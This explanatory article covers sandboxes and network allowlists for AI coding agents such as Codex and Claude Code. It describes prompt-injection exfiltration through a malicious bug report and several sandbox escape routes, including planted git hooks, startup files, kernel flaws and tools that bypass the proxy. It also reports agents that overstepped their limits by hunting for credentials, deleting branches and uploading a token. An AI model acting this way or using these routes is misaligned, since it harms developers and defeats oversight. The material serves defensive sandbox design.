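# Sandboxes for AI coding agents: network allowlists and the trade-off between security and usability

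## Why run a coding agent in a sandbox?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits code and runs commands to complete a task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing test", and the agent works on the developer's real files, sometimes for hours, installing software and running programs. A sandbox is an environment that restricts the files, network hosts and system functions available to the programs inside it. Without one, the agent's commands can do anything the developer could do from a terminal, including deleting a folder or uploading a file of passwords.

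### How the agent runs commands

The language model cannot run anything by itself. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen explains that the model behind Codex runs in the cloud, while a program on the developer's laptop, the harness, manages the conversation and carries out the commands. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how the harness puts the user's request into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic describes the same loop in Claude Code.

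By default, Codex runs with the permissions of the person who started it, so, as Wiesen puts it, "it can do everything the user can do". On a developer's laptop, that usually includes access to the source code of several projects, the SSH keys the developer uses to log in to other machines, and access tokens for cloud services.

The agent adds each command's output to the model's prompt, no matter who wrote the text. If the agent opens a web page or bug report written by a stranger, the prompt then contains both the developer's request and the stranger's text, and the model may follow instructions in the stranger's text.

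### One command, many programs

Reading each command before it runs is not enough, because a short command can start a great deal of code that doesn't appear in it. For example, `npm install` downloads the JavaScript libraries that a project needs, and the libraries those depend on. According to npm's documentation, this command can trigger seven successive scripts, and if a package contains a certain build file, npm also compiles native code.

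For years npm automatically ran install scripts from the libraries it downloaded, so a developer who approved one install command was also approving programs by people they had never heard of. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced in June that the next version would run these scripts only where a project explicitly allows them, and the blogger Stéphane Robert dates the change to July 2026. npm's current documentation describes approving scripts package by package. According to Robert's comparison, Go never ran code at install time, but Ruby's package manager still can when it builds native extensions, and Python's can when it installs from a source archive.

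Blocking install scripts helps, but it only postpones running the downloaded code. The developer installed the libraries to use them, and the agent will probably next run the test suite, which loads them.

A useful limit therefore has to cover a command and everything it starts. OpenAI states in *Sandbox*, its documentation page on confining Codex, that tools such as `git`, package managers and test runners inherit the boundaries of the command that launched them. As of October 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes the same inheritance for its shell commands. The operating system enforces the limits while the programs run, so the limits hold even if a command does more than its name suggests.

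### Four causes of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. One agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files and environment variables for other access tokens. Another reason is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it might delete a shared resource that it thinks is a test copy. Some cases fall between the two. When a user told an agent to "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to somebody else.

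The third cause is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads to redirect it from the user's task. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported a case in July in which hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and tracking work on it, could steer coding agents to sensitive data with the developer's own permissions.

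The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. A hypothetical example is an agent that switches off a machine's logging so that nobody can see what it does next. Anthropic wrote in early 2026 that it did not see misalignment of this kind in practice, though it has since replaced the models it was writing about.

Preventing all four by improving the model would take four different remedies. For instance, better judgement about what a user has authorised does nothing for an agent that a stranger's text has already redirected. A sandbox addresses all four in the same way, because each cause ends in an attempt to open or change a file or connect to a host, and the sandbox permits or refuses that attempt by rule, whatever the agent's motive. Anthropic writes that the boundary "holds regardless of what the model chose to run". OpenAI likewise says that the developer relies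 on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions.

The drawback of a rule that ignores the agent's motive is that it also ignores what the user wanted. Anthropic lists three past incidents at the company: an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted to change the structure of a production database. All three actions targeted other machines, so limits on the laptop's files would not have prevented them. A network limit would have stopped them only if it blocked the destination, and a developer may well want the agent to reach the company's code host. A sandbox therefore rules out some accidents, but it cannot distinguish a deletion the user requested from an unrequested one if its rules allow both.

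### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Sandbox designers who restrict the network worry most about data theft. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described an agent as vulnerable when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can then hide instructions in the untrusted content that cause the agent to send out the private data. Removing any one of the three conditions stops this particular attack. A coding agent in ordinary use meets all three, because it reads private code, consults material that other people wrote, and downloads files.

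OpenAI's own documentation contains a worked example. In OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a user asks Codex to fix an issue, which is a bug report filed on a code-hosting site. The report describes a script that supposedly produces an error, and asks the reader to run the script and provide the output. It looks like an ordinary request to reproduce a bug. In fact the script takes the last commit, the most recently saved set of changes to the project, and sends it to a server on the internet. Codex runs the script as part of the repair, and the attacker has the data. (The example dates from 3 June 2025, the day OpenAI gave the cloud version of Codex internet access; Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, reproduced it that day.)

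This attack doesn't exploit a software flaw in the usual sense. The agent was allowed to read the commit because it was part of the project the agent was working on, and no sensible file restriction would have hidden it. The last step, the upload, is the one a simple rule can stop. If the sandbox has no internet access, the script still runs, but it can't send the commit out.

Willison argues in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three elements, and that outbound communication is usually the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. In Willison's view, a filter that catches 99% of malicious instructions is not enough, because an adversary will keep trying until one gets through.

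A good enough model, with a good enough reviewer model checking its actions, might make the network limit redundant. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 prompt-injection scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models when a reviewer model checked their actions. The same scenarios succeeded about 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode, in which the agent asks for no approval and the sandbox is off.

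Willison was not persuaded and asked for more independent confirmation. The doubt comes from the problem of hidden programs. A malicious package might include instructions to fetch supporting files before running the tests, using a tool that is itself malicious. The agent follows a plausible setup step, and the theft then happens inside code that neither model has examined. Resistance to suspicious text helps little here, but a network limit still works as long as the thief's server is not a permitted destination.

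### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic argues in *Beyond permission prompts*, its launch article for the Claude Code sandbox, that network limits fail without file limits, and vice versa. By that argument, restricting only the network is not enough, even if outbound access is the easiest element to remove.

Without a network limit, a compromised agent can read a secret, such as an SSH key, and send it elsewhere. The limit matters because the default file rules in Codex and Claude Code mostly restrict writing. Wiesen writes that Codex's default mode can read files almost anywhere. Commands in the Claude Code sandbox can also read nearly the whole computer by default, including credential files, unless the user has listed those files for protection.

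A sandboxed command can bypass the network limit if nothing limits which files it can change. Programs outside the sandbox also read files from the developer's disk, as a terminal does when it loads its startup settings. If a sandboxed command can alter those files, it can add instructions that will run later in a program with the developer's full network access. Anthropic warns of this for users who turn file isolation off but keep network isolation on. The write limit therefore protects the sandbox as well as the developer's work.

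### Blocking by default, and what it costs

Agent sandboxes mostly start with an allowlist, a list of permitted network destinations. Everything else is blocked or needs approval, which is called default blocking. The alternative is a denylist, which lists bad destinations, but an attacker can always set up a new server that nobody has listed. When an agent tries to reach a host that isn't on the allowlist, the attempt may fail or raise an approval request, a prompt that appears when an action isn't covered by the agent's current permissions. A person, or increasingly a reviewer model, answers the request.

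The products apply the principle unevenly. For tasks in Codex cloud, which run on remote machines, OpenAI keeps internet access off while the agent works, although the setup scripts that run beforehand have full access. On a developer's own computer, Codex's default mode also keeps network access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In Claude Code, as of October 2026, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on. The list of allowed domains then starts empty, and in the ordinary manual mode the first command that needs a new domain raises an approval request. In a May account of how its own staff use Codex, OpenAI (2026) describes a policy that permits expected destinations, blocks some outright and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

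A sandbox can make an agent more convenient to use, because the agent can run routine commands inside it without asking. Before Codex had a sandbox for Windows, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or turn on Full Access. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Fewer prompts also help reduce approval fatigue, in which users become less attentive after many routine requests.

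"If we limited file writes too much, the sandbox would hurt user productivity", Wiesen writes. Limiting network access causes the same problem more acutely, because so much ordinary programming depends on the network. An agent that cannot reach a package registry cannot install a missing library, and one that cannot reach a documentation site may have to guess how that library works. The developer has to find out which domains a project needs, which OpenAI predicts will take "some trial and error". Anthropic's engineers call sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

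Anthropic lists Docker, which developers use to package and run software, as incompatible with the Claude Code sandbox. Most database drivers cannot connect from inside the sandbox, even to a host the user has allowed, because they do not send their traffic through its proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards or refuses each outbound request. For both, the documented solution is to run the command outside the sandbox, where it has the developer's full access.

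## How does a sandbox confine the commands an agent runs?

Codex and Claude Code confine a command by having the operating system start it with fewer permissions than the developer has. The kernel, the core program of the operating system, enforces these limits. Other programs cannot use the disk or network hardware directly, so to open a file or a connection they make a system call, a request that the kernel can refuse.

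### One command, from launch to refusal

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test, and the model returns a tool call to run `npm test`. Code in one of the project's libraries tries to add a line to the shell's startup file in the developer's home folder. If it succeeded, the line would run every time the developer opened a terminal.

The harness determines what a command may do before running it. According to the independent blog post *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026), every Codex command passes through one central routine, along with a policy that specifies which folders the command may write to and what network access it has. The harness translates this policy into the kind of rules the operating system accepts, then runs the command under them.

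npm then starts Node, the program that runs JavaScript, and Node starts the test runner, which loads the library. On macOS and Linux, a program usually starts another by making a copy of itself, and the copy then loads the new program's code. The restrictions belong to the running process and not to the program file, so the copy has them too, and loading new code doesn't remove them. A child process can give up more permissions, but it can't get back any that its parent lacked.

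When the library tries to open the startup file for writing, its request has to pass two checks. The developer's account owns the file, so the ordinary permission check would allow the write. But the sandbox rule blocks it because the file is outside the project folder. The library receives an error and the file is unchanged.

Programs handle a blocked write like any other failed write. The tests may crash with an error such as "permission denied", or the library may ignore the error and carry on. If the command fails, the harness passes the output back to the model. Codex then requests approval for work that needs to cross the sandbox boundary. According to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, the model in Claude Code analyses the failure and may retry the command outside the sandbox, which normally requires the user's permission. The `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting can turn off these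 retries.

### macOS: Seatbelt

macOS has a built-in sandboxing mechanism called Seatbelt, so users don't have to install anything. The harness writes a profile, a text file of rules about which operations a process may perform on which paths, and macOS starts the command under that profile. Codex generates the profile itself, so changing the limits only requires generating a different file.

Seatbelt's weak point is its documentation. When OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex in April 2025, Willison (2025) found that its sandbox used `sandbox-exec`, a program that comes with macOS but is "grossly under-documented". Anthropic also relies on Seatbelt, so both companies partly have to discover its rules by testing.

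Seatbelt checks a file's real location, after following any shortcuts in the file system. On a Mac, `/tmp` is a shortcut to `/private/tmp`, so Anthropic tells users to allow `/private/tmp` instead of `/tmp`.

### Linux: bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp

Linux has no single equivalent of Seatbelt. Sandbox makers combine several kernel features, and each restricts something different.

Bubblewrap is a small program that starts a command inside new namespaces, each of which gives the command a private view of some part of the system. A file-system namespace can let the command read the whole disk but write only inside the project. A network namespace can block all outside connections except any route the sandbox provides to a proxy. In the `npm test` example, the startup file would be read-only, so the library couldn't change it.

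Landlock gives a process a list of folders it may read or write, and the kernel checks each attempt against the list. The process's view of the disk doesn't change. Later versions of Landlock added limits on sending signals to processes outside the sandbox and on TCP ports, the numbered endpoints that most internet connections use. Landlock doesn't cover UDP, the other common way of sending data over the internet.

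Seccomp filters the system calls a process makes. It can block a process from opening any network connection, or from using rarely needed calls that have caused security problems in the past. It is a poor tool for protecting particular files, because a program passes a file's name as a pointer to memory, and a seccomp filter can read only the pointer.

Codex has changed the combination of mechanisms it uses for sandboxing on Linux. In November 2025, Willison (2025) found in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that it used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network. By June 2026, OpenAI's documentation told Linux users to install bubblewrap first, so older descriptions of its sandbox are out of date on this point. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap.

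Bubblewrap needs user namespaces to work without administrator rights, but some Linux distributions restrict this kernel feature because attackers have used it to reach flaws in the kernel. Ubuntu has restricted it by default since version 24.04, so the sandbox may not start there until someone makes an exception. In mid-2026, Anthropic recommended an exception for bubblewrap alone, while OpenAI recommended lifting the restriction for every program on the machine, which is simpler but removes a protection unrelated to the agent.

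The choice of mechanism also affects whether the sandbox protects files created during a session. Git, the version-control program, runs scripts from a project's `.git/hooks` folder at certain moments, such as just before a commit. Developers often commit from an ordinary terminal, where a script left in that folder by an agent's command would run with full access. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a package that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to any program the user chooses, therefore blocks writes to that folder while leaving the rest of the project writable. On macOS, Seatbelt applies the rule at each write, so it also protects repositories the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of forbidden paths only once, at launch. If the agent later clones another repository into the project, the list doesn't cover that repository's hooks, and Anthropic advises Linux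 users to review whatever an unattended session created.

### Windows: restricted tokens and separate accounts

Windows has several isolation features, but Wiesen's team at OpenAI found that none of them suited a coding agent. (Vaughan (2026), in *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*, dates Wiesen's account to 13 May 2026.) The team rejected three candidates:

- AppContainer is Windows' native sandbox for apps. It suits a program that can list in advance everything it will need, and an agent that may call Git, Python or any build tool can't do that.
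- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. It isolates well, but Codex needs the developer's own files and installed tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include it.
- Integrity levels are labels that stop less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files. Codex could run at the low level in a project folder with the same label, but then every other low-level process on the computer could write to the project as well.

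So the team built its own sandbox, starting with file writes. Windows identifies each user and group by a security identifier, or SID, and each file has a list of the SIDs that may use it. Codex creates a synthetic SID for the sandbox, one that belongs to no real person, and adds it to the permission list of the project folder. It then runs commands under a write-restricted token, which identifies the process to Windows. Windows allows a write only if the user has permission to write to the file and at least one SID on a short list attached to the token does too.

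In the `npm test` example, the library's write to a startup file in the home folder passes the user check because the file belongs to the developer, but fails the SID check because nobody has given the sandbox's SID access to that file. The short list also contains the built-in group Everyone, so a write to a folder that Windows lets anyone write to would pass both checks.

Restricting network access was harder because OpenAI wanted a sandbox that didn't need administrator rights, which ruled out creating rules in Windows Firewall. The first prototype instead changed the settings that developer tools read, so that Git and package installers would try to connect through a dead address and fail. This stopped most ordinary tools, but Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". Any program, hostile or harmless, could bypass it by ignoring the settings and opening its own connection.

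OpenAI gave up on avoiding administrator rights and turned to Windows Firewall, which can block a user or a program but can't filter by a synthetic SID on a token. A rule against Codex wouldn't cover the Python process that Codex starts, and a rule against Python would also block the developer's own Python work. OpenAI therefore runs sandboxed commands as a different user, still with the write-restricted token. Setup creates two local accounts for this, one offline and one online, and a firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from the offline account.

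A separate user account also has drawbacks. By default, one Windows user can't read another's home folder, so setup has to give the sandbox accounts read access to the places developers commonly use. It does this in the background because changing permissions on a large folder can be slow. Codex also needed an extra program that runs as the sandbox user and launches the commands, because Windows wouldn't let the main program launch them directly as that user. Wiesen concedes that the system isn't particularly simple.

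As of November 2026, the sandbox built into Anthropic's Claude Code doesn't run directly on Windows. The documentation points Windows users to WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows, or to a container or virtual machine.

### Does the sandbox share the host's kernel?

Under Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock and the Windows design, the command still runs on the host's kernel, which also runs the developer's browser and email. A sandboxed command can escape by exploiting a flaw in that kernel that lets a process gain extra privileges.

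Docker, the best-known container system, packages a program with its own files and gives it separate namespaces, so that it appears to run on a machine of its own. The program is still a process on the kernel underneath, so a kernel flaw threatens a container in the same way as it threatens the default Codex or Claude Code sandbox. A container hides the developer's home folder more thoroughly than those sandboxes do, because it contains only what someone put into it.

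A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, running a guest operating system with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still has to break out of the imitated hardware to reach the host. MicroVMs such as Firecracker are virtual machines that leave out most of the imitated hardware to start quickly. Anthropic says a dedicated virtual machine "provides the strongest separation" of the options it documents. Google's gVisor lies in between. It handles a program's system calls with a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program on the host.

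Besides kernel flaws, flaws in the software that starts containers can also let a command escape. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a 2024 flaw in runc, which starts many containers. runc left open a reference to a folder on the host, and a specially made container could use it to reach the host's files. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, but any agent sandbox built on containers is exposed to flaws of this kind.

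Agents may also look for such flaws themselves. Rashidi describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test that places models in containers with known weaknesses, such as faulty settings and kernel flaws, and measures whether they can break out. Capable models found and exploited the weaknesses. The researchers had planted these weaknesses, so the result is weak evidence of how often well-maintained containers have exploitable flaws, but it is a reason not to rely on flaws going unnoticed.

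A separate kernel also avoids the Claude Code sandbox's incompatibility with Docker. Anthropic warns that giving a sandboxed command access to the host's Docker service would in effect give it access to the whole host. Docker's product, Docker Sandboxes, runs the agent in a microVM with its own Docker service, so the agent can build and start containers without using the host's.

Even a strong sandbox doesn't protect the files a developer shares with it. If a microVM can write to the project folder, a command running inside it can damage the project files on the developer's disk.

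### Sandlock and the cost of starting

Sandboxes with stronger isolation usually take longer to start. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock* that one agent task may run short commands dozens of times a minute, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds on each becomes noticeable. They built Sandlock, an open-source Linux sandbox that shares the host's kernel and needs no administrator rights.

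Sandlock enforces a rule differently depending on whether it can be decided before the command starts. Whether a command may write to a certain folder can be decided in advance, so Sandlock gives that rule to Landlock, and the kernel enforces it without further help. The host a command will connect to is known only when it tries to connect, so seccomp pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a program outside the sandbox, which checks the destination and makes the connection for the command.

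A hostile program could swap an approved address for another between the check and the connection. Sandlock's supervisor prevents this by reading the address once and connecting with its own copy. It refuses any request it can't safely decide on.

The supervisor can also tighten the rules while a command is running. Installing a project's libraries requires the network, but the tests that follow may not need it. Sandlock can detect when the test runner starts and withdraw network access from then on. Wang and Zheng warn that a program's name is only a cue for changing the rules, since hostile code can rename a tool, and the protection comes from the network rule itself.

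They measured start-up time by running a trivial command 20 times on a workstation with a six-core laptop processor. Sandlock added roughly 5 milliseconds, for a total of about 6 milliseconds, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. The table gives their approximate start-up times for more tools, but they benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker.

| Tool | Kernel the command runs on | Approximate start-up time (Wang and Zheng) |
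|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | the host's | 6 ms |
| bubblewrap | the host's | 30 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | its own | 100 ms |
| gVisor | a substitute, on top of the host's | 200 ms |
| Docker, without administrator rights | the host's | 300 ms |

If an agent ran 30 commands a minute, each in a fresh sandbox, startup would add nine seconds of waiting per minute with Docker and about a fifth of a second with Sandlock. A developer who starts one container in the morning and works in it all day waits for startup only once. In the table, Docker starts more slowly than Firecracker despite sharing the host's kernel, so sharing a kernel doesn't by itself make a sandbox quick to start.

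Supervision also adds delay while a command runs. When the supervisor handled network messages, a round trip between two local programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The difference would be unnoticeable next to a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

There is less evidence for Sandlock's security than for its speed. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file and connecting to a host not on the allowlist. Sandlock followed its rules in all ten, but nobody was trying to break it. The paper does not claim protection against kernel flaws, and it recommends a microVM for hostile code on machines that several customers share.

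### Where to put the boundary

A developer also has to decide which parts of the agent to sandbox, because shell commands are only one way an agent acts on a computer.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands and any processes they start. The agent's tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, under Claude Code's permission settings. Hooks, which are commands the user has set to run automatically at certain points in a session, also run outside it. So do MCP servers, plug-in programs that use the Model Context Protocol standard to give an agent extra tools, such as access to a database or an issue tracker. If Claude operates other apps by controlling the screen, it does so on the real desktop.

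OpenAI states that Codex's sandbox covers the agent's built-in file operations as well as the commands the agent starts. In *Inside the Codex sandbox*, Bolin (2026) presents a `codex sandbox` command and uses it to confine a plug-in (MCP) server.

Both products also let users exempt particular commands. OpenAI's rules for its own engineers let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, and Claude Code has a list of excluded commands for tools such as Docker. Anything an exempted command starts is also unconfined, so exempting a command that only displays information is much less risky than exempting a build tool that runs whatever code the project contains.

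Confining only the commands also leaves the agent program itself unconfined, and that program can have flaws. Rashidi describes a flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 that let the program run a project's code before the user had said whether to trust the project. Anthropic has fixed it. A sandbox that covers only the model's shell commands would probably not have contained that code, because no command from the model started it. At the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, researchers demonstrated working attacks on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, under rules that excluded any attack that depended on an unsafe mode.

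A developer can run the whole agent inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine, so that file tools, plug-in servers and hooks have the same limits as shell commands. Anthropic requires this for its bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval. Bypass mode leaves the built-in sandbox on, but that sandbox alone is not enough, because without approval requests the file tools and plug-ins would have almost no check on them.

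A sandbox that contains the agent itself must let it reach its model over the internet and usually write to its own settings folder. If the whole folder is writable, a confined session could add a hook or a plug-in server to the settings, which would run without limits the next time the developer started the agent outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore advises users to block writes to the files that hold such settings.

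The agent also needs a key to use its model, but every library the agent runs could access a key inside the sandbox. *Docker Sandboxes Kits* (Bisi, 2026) describes how Docker Sandboxes keeps the key outside by using a proxy on the host to add the credentials to outgoing requests, so the agent never sees them. Anthropic runs its cloud sessions in virtual machines that it manages. It similarly keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and gives the session narrower credentials for the repository.

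A third placement keeps the agent on the developer's computer and sends its commands to a separate machine. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes three prototypes of this kind that Willison released in November for Claude Code, Codex and a smaller agent called Pi. One emulates a PC inside Node, another uses Apple's container software, and the third uses Microsoft's Quicksand with the emulator QEMU. Each runs commands in a small Linux machine that can access only the folders the user has shared. The machine has no network access unless the user starts a proxy and lists the permitted hosts.

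Willison also considered putting the agent inside the sandbox but kept it outside, where it can't modify itself or its immediate surroundings and the boundary is easier to inspect. Part of the motive was to try cheaper models, or ones that run on the developer's own computer. Such models make more mistakes, are more vulnerable to prompt injection, and lack the safety checks that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own products.

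An external sandbox confines only what the agent sends to it. In Willison's demonstration, the command that starts Pi turns off Pi's built-in tools, so that Pi also reads and edits files inside the Linux machine. Any tool left on would act on the developer's computer, as would plug-in servers and hooks the agent starts there. A flaw in the agent program would still expose everything the developer can reach.

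Wiesen's objection to Windows Sandbox applies to this design too. Commands run with the tools in the Linux machine instead of the ones the developer has installed, so a project that needs a Mac to build can't be built there. Commands can also escape the sandbox through the shared folder. If they can write to a project's `.git/hooks` folder, a script planted there will run on the developer's own machine at the next commit.

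In all three placements, the agent sends the developer's requests and the contents of the files it reads to the company that runs its model, just as it would without a sandbox.

### When the sandbox fails to start

According to Anthropic's May documentation, if the sandbox can't start, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code's default is to show a warning and run the commands without the sandbox. This is called failing open. A sandbox that fails closed would block the commands instead.

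The default keeps the agent usable on machines that can't run the sandbox, and the user's permission settings still apply, so many commands will need approval. It is riskier in unattended work, where nobody reads the warning, and in bypass mode, where almost nothing else restricts commands. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code stop with an error instead. Anthropic intends this setting for organisations that require the sandbox, but it also suits anyone who has turned off approval requests because they trust the sandbox.

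If Codex can't find bubblewrap on Linux, it falls back to its own helper program, which also depends on user namespaces. It shows a warning at start-up if bubblewrap is missing or the helper can't create the namespace. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later, and on an older kernel it refuses to run rather than run with fewer protections.

A sandbox can also start in a weakened state. Bubblewrap often can't create its namespaces inside a container, so Claude Code has a setting, `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, that lets Bubblewrap run there. Anthropic says this "considerably weakens security" and advises using it only where something else, such as the container, provides the isolation. If a developer copies that setting to a laptop without other isolation, the sandbox will still be on but will provide much less protection.

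If Anthropic's sandbox runtime can't find its settings file in the usual place, it starts anyway, with the network blocked and writes limited to a few folders of its own. This failure is safe, and the user will probably notice it because ordinary work stops. But the user's own rules aren't in force, and Anthropic warns against assuming they have loaded just because the runtime starts without errors. If the file is unreadable or invalid, the runtime doesn't start.

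In Claude Code, the `/sandbox` command opens a panel that lists missing components, but testing the sandbox directly is more reliable. The developer can ask the agent to create an empty file in the home folder, outside the project, and see whether the attempt fails. The home folder is a better target than a system folder, where ordinary permissions would block the write even without a sandbox. The agent should use a shell command for the test because Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover the agent's file-editing tool. If the agent asks to repeat the command outside the sandbox, the first attempt was blocked and the developer can decline. The developer can test the network limit in the same way by asking the agent to contact a host that isn't on the allowlist.

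A user can confirm that a command ran in a virtual machine by checking which system it ran on. In Willison's demonstration on a Mac, the command `uname -a`, which prints the name and version of the kernel, printed Linux. The same command can't confirm that a container is in use on a Linux computer, because the container shares the host's kernel and the command prints the same version in both.

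## How does a network allowlist decide what gets out?

An allowlist contains host names such as `registry.npmjs.org`, but when a program opens a connection, the kernel receives only an IP address and a port. The data that follows is usually encrypted. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a paper about checking agents' system calls, gives an example in which installing a package and sending stolen files to an attacker's server both appear as a connection to some address on port 443.

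Listing permitted IP addresses instead of domain names works badly, because large services change their addresses and many sites can share one. In *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, a developer at the software consultancy INNOQ describes giving up on a firewall that would have required approving individual addresses without knowing which domains they belonged to. OpenAI publishes a sample firewall for development containers and advises anyone who relies on it for domain rules to add a way to refresh the DNS lookups.

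Most agent sandboxes use a proxy to decide which connections to allow, because a program that uses a proxy has to specify the host it is connecting to. The sandbox removes every direct route to the network, so programs can reach it only through the proxy.

### One way out

On Linux, Claude Code starts each sandboxed command in a network namespace that has no connection to the developer's network. The command's traffic leaves through a Unix socket, a channel between two programs on the same computer. The socket appears as a file, so the namespace doesn't block it. *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes a runtime for coding agents, explains that a small program inside the sandbox listens on the port where tools expect to find a proxy, and passes whatever it receives through the socket to the real proxy outside. When several agents run on one machine, each can see the others' sockets, so Aegis OS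 requires a random token with every connection to prevent one agent from using another's proxy and benefiting from its rules.

On macOS, a Seatbelt profile denies all outbound connections except those to the one port on `localhost` (the developer's own machine) where the proxy listens. Claude Code's macOS setting `allowLocalBinding` opens every local port, and Anthropic warns that a command could then use a local service that requires no login, such as a debugger, to act outside the sandbox. *AgentBouncer* allows all local connections on the grounds that they never leave the development environment. That reasoning holds in an environment that contains only the agent's own work, but not on a laptop where the developer runs other services.

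The sandbox gives programs the proxy's address through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which curl, npm and many other tools read when they start. But a program can ignore these variables. A database driver that does so, for example, can connect to any host unless the sandbox also blocks direct connections. The first Codex prototype for Windows had this weakness because it relied on the variables alone. Blaxel, which sells cloud sandboxes, warns customers that its domain filter doesn't filter traffic from tools that ignore the variables.

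INNOQ's developer built the two parts separately. The agents run in a Linux virtual machine on a Mac, and the proxy, a long-established program called Squid, runs on the Mac itself. Proxy variables set inside the virtual machine directed tools that follow them to Squid. Rules in nftables, the Linux firewall, dropped nearly all other outbound traffic. The developer tested the block by running curl with the variables turned off.

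The firewall rules disappeared at the first reboot. They also had to load after Docker's rules, or the project's integration tests would fail. A small service now loads them in the right order, and if it fails, a flashing warning appears in the terminal. Taking the whole network offline would have been safer, but it also cut the SSH connection the developer used to control the virtual machine.

*Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in restricted environments, tests its sandbox more systematically. A firewall rule tied to the agent's user account rejects any traffic that bypasses the proxy. Before the agent starts, a set of probes confirms that each restriction blocks what it should. Other probes try to get around the restrictions, for instance by connecting directly to an IP address, using a different port or starting a child process. A last group checks that permitted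 operations still work, which catches a sandbox that is too strict.

### A package install, step by step

Suppose a developer has allowed `registry.npmjs.org` in Claude Code, and the agent runs `npm install` inside the sandbox on Linux.

1. npm reads the proxy's address from `HTTPS_PROXY` and connects to it through the relay.
2. npm sends a CONNECT request, which asks the proxy to open a tunnel to `registry.npmjs.org` on port 443.
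3. The proxy compares the name with the denied and allowed domains.
4. The proxy looks up the name's IP address and checks that it doesn't point back at the developer's own machine.
5. The proxy connects to that address and tells npm that the tunnel is open. From then on it copies data in both directions without reading it.

npm and the registry then set up TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses, through the tunnel. npm checks the registry's certificate just as it would without a proxy, so the proxy can't impersonate the registry.

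If the name matches a denied domain, the proxy returns a 403 error and doesn't connect. If the name is on neither the allowlist nor the denylist, Claude Code keeps the command waiting while a person or a reviewer model decides, unless a stricter setting refuses it outright. After a refusal, the command's result includes the name of the blocked host, so the model can tell a blocked request from a server failure.

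Refusing a blocked connection quickly is useful. If a firewall silently drops the traffic instead, the tool waits until it times out, which can take minutes, and the agent then has to guess what went wrong.

One install command may need more than one host. For example, npm can fetch a library from a registry on the allowlist, but the install still fails if the library then has to download a ready-built program from a code host that isn't on the list.

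### How the rules match

OpenAI's *Permissions*, the documentation for a beta feature that groups Codex's file and network rules into named profiles, defines four kinds of host pattern:

- `example.com` matches that host only.
- `*.example.com` matches subdomains such as `api.example.com`, but not `example.com` itself.
- `**.example.com` matches both.
- `*` matches every public host that no other rule denies, and can only appear in a rule that allows.

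Codex ignores capitalization, surrounding spaces and a final dot in hostnames. It also strips a simple port number from a pattern, so adding `:443` apparently doesn't limit the rule to that port. In Claude Code, an entry with a port covers only that port, and an entry without one covers every port on the host. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system for running agents in microVMs, where a hostname without a port permits only the two standard web ports, 443 and 80.

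The notation also varies. In Squid, the leading dot in `.openai.com` makes the entry match the domain and all its subdomains. Claude Code accepts `*.example.com` and a lone `*`, but a pattern such as `example.*` in one of its web-fetch rules has no effect on sandboxed commands. A developer who copies a list from one product to another may therefore allow or block hosts without noticing.

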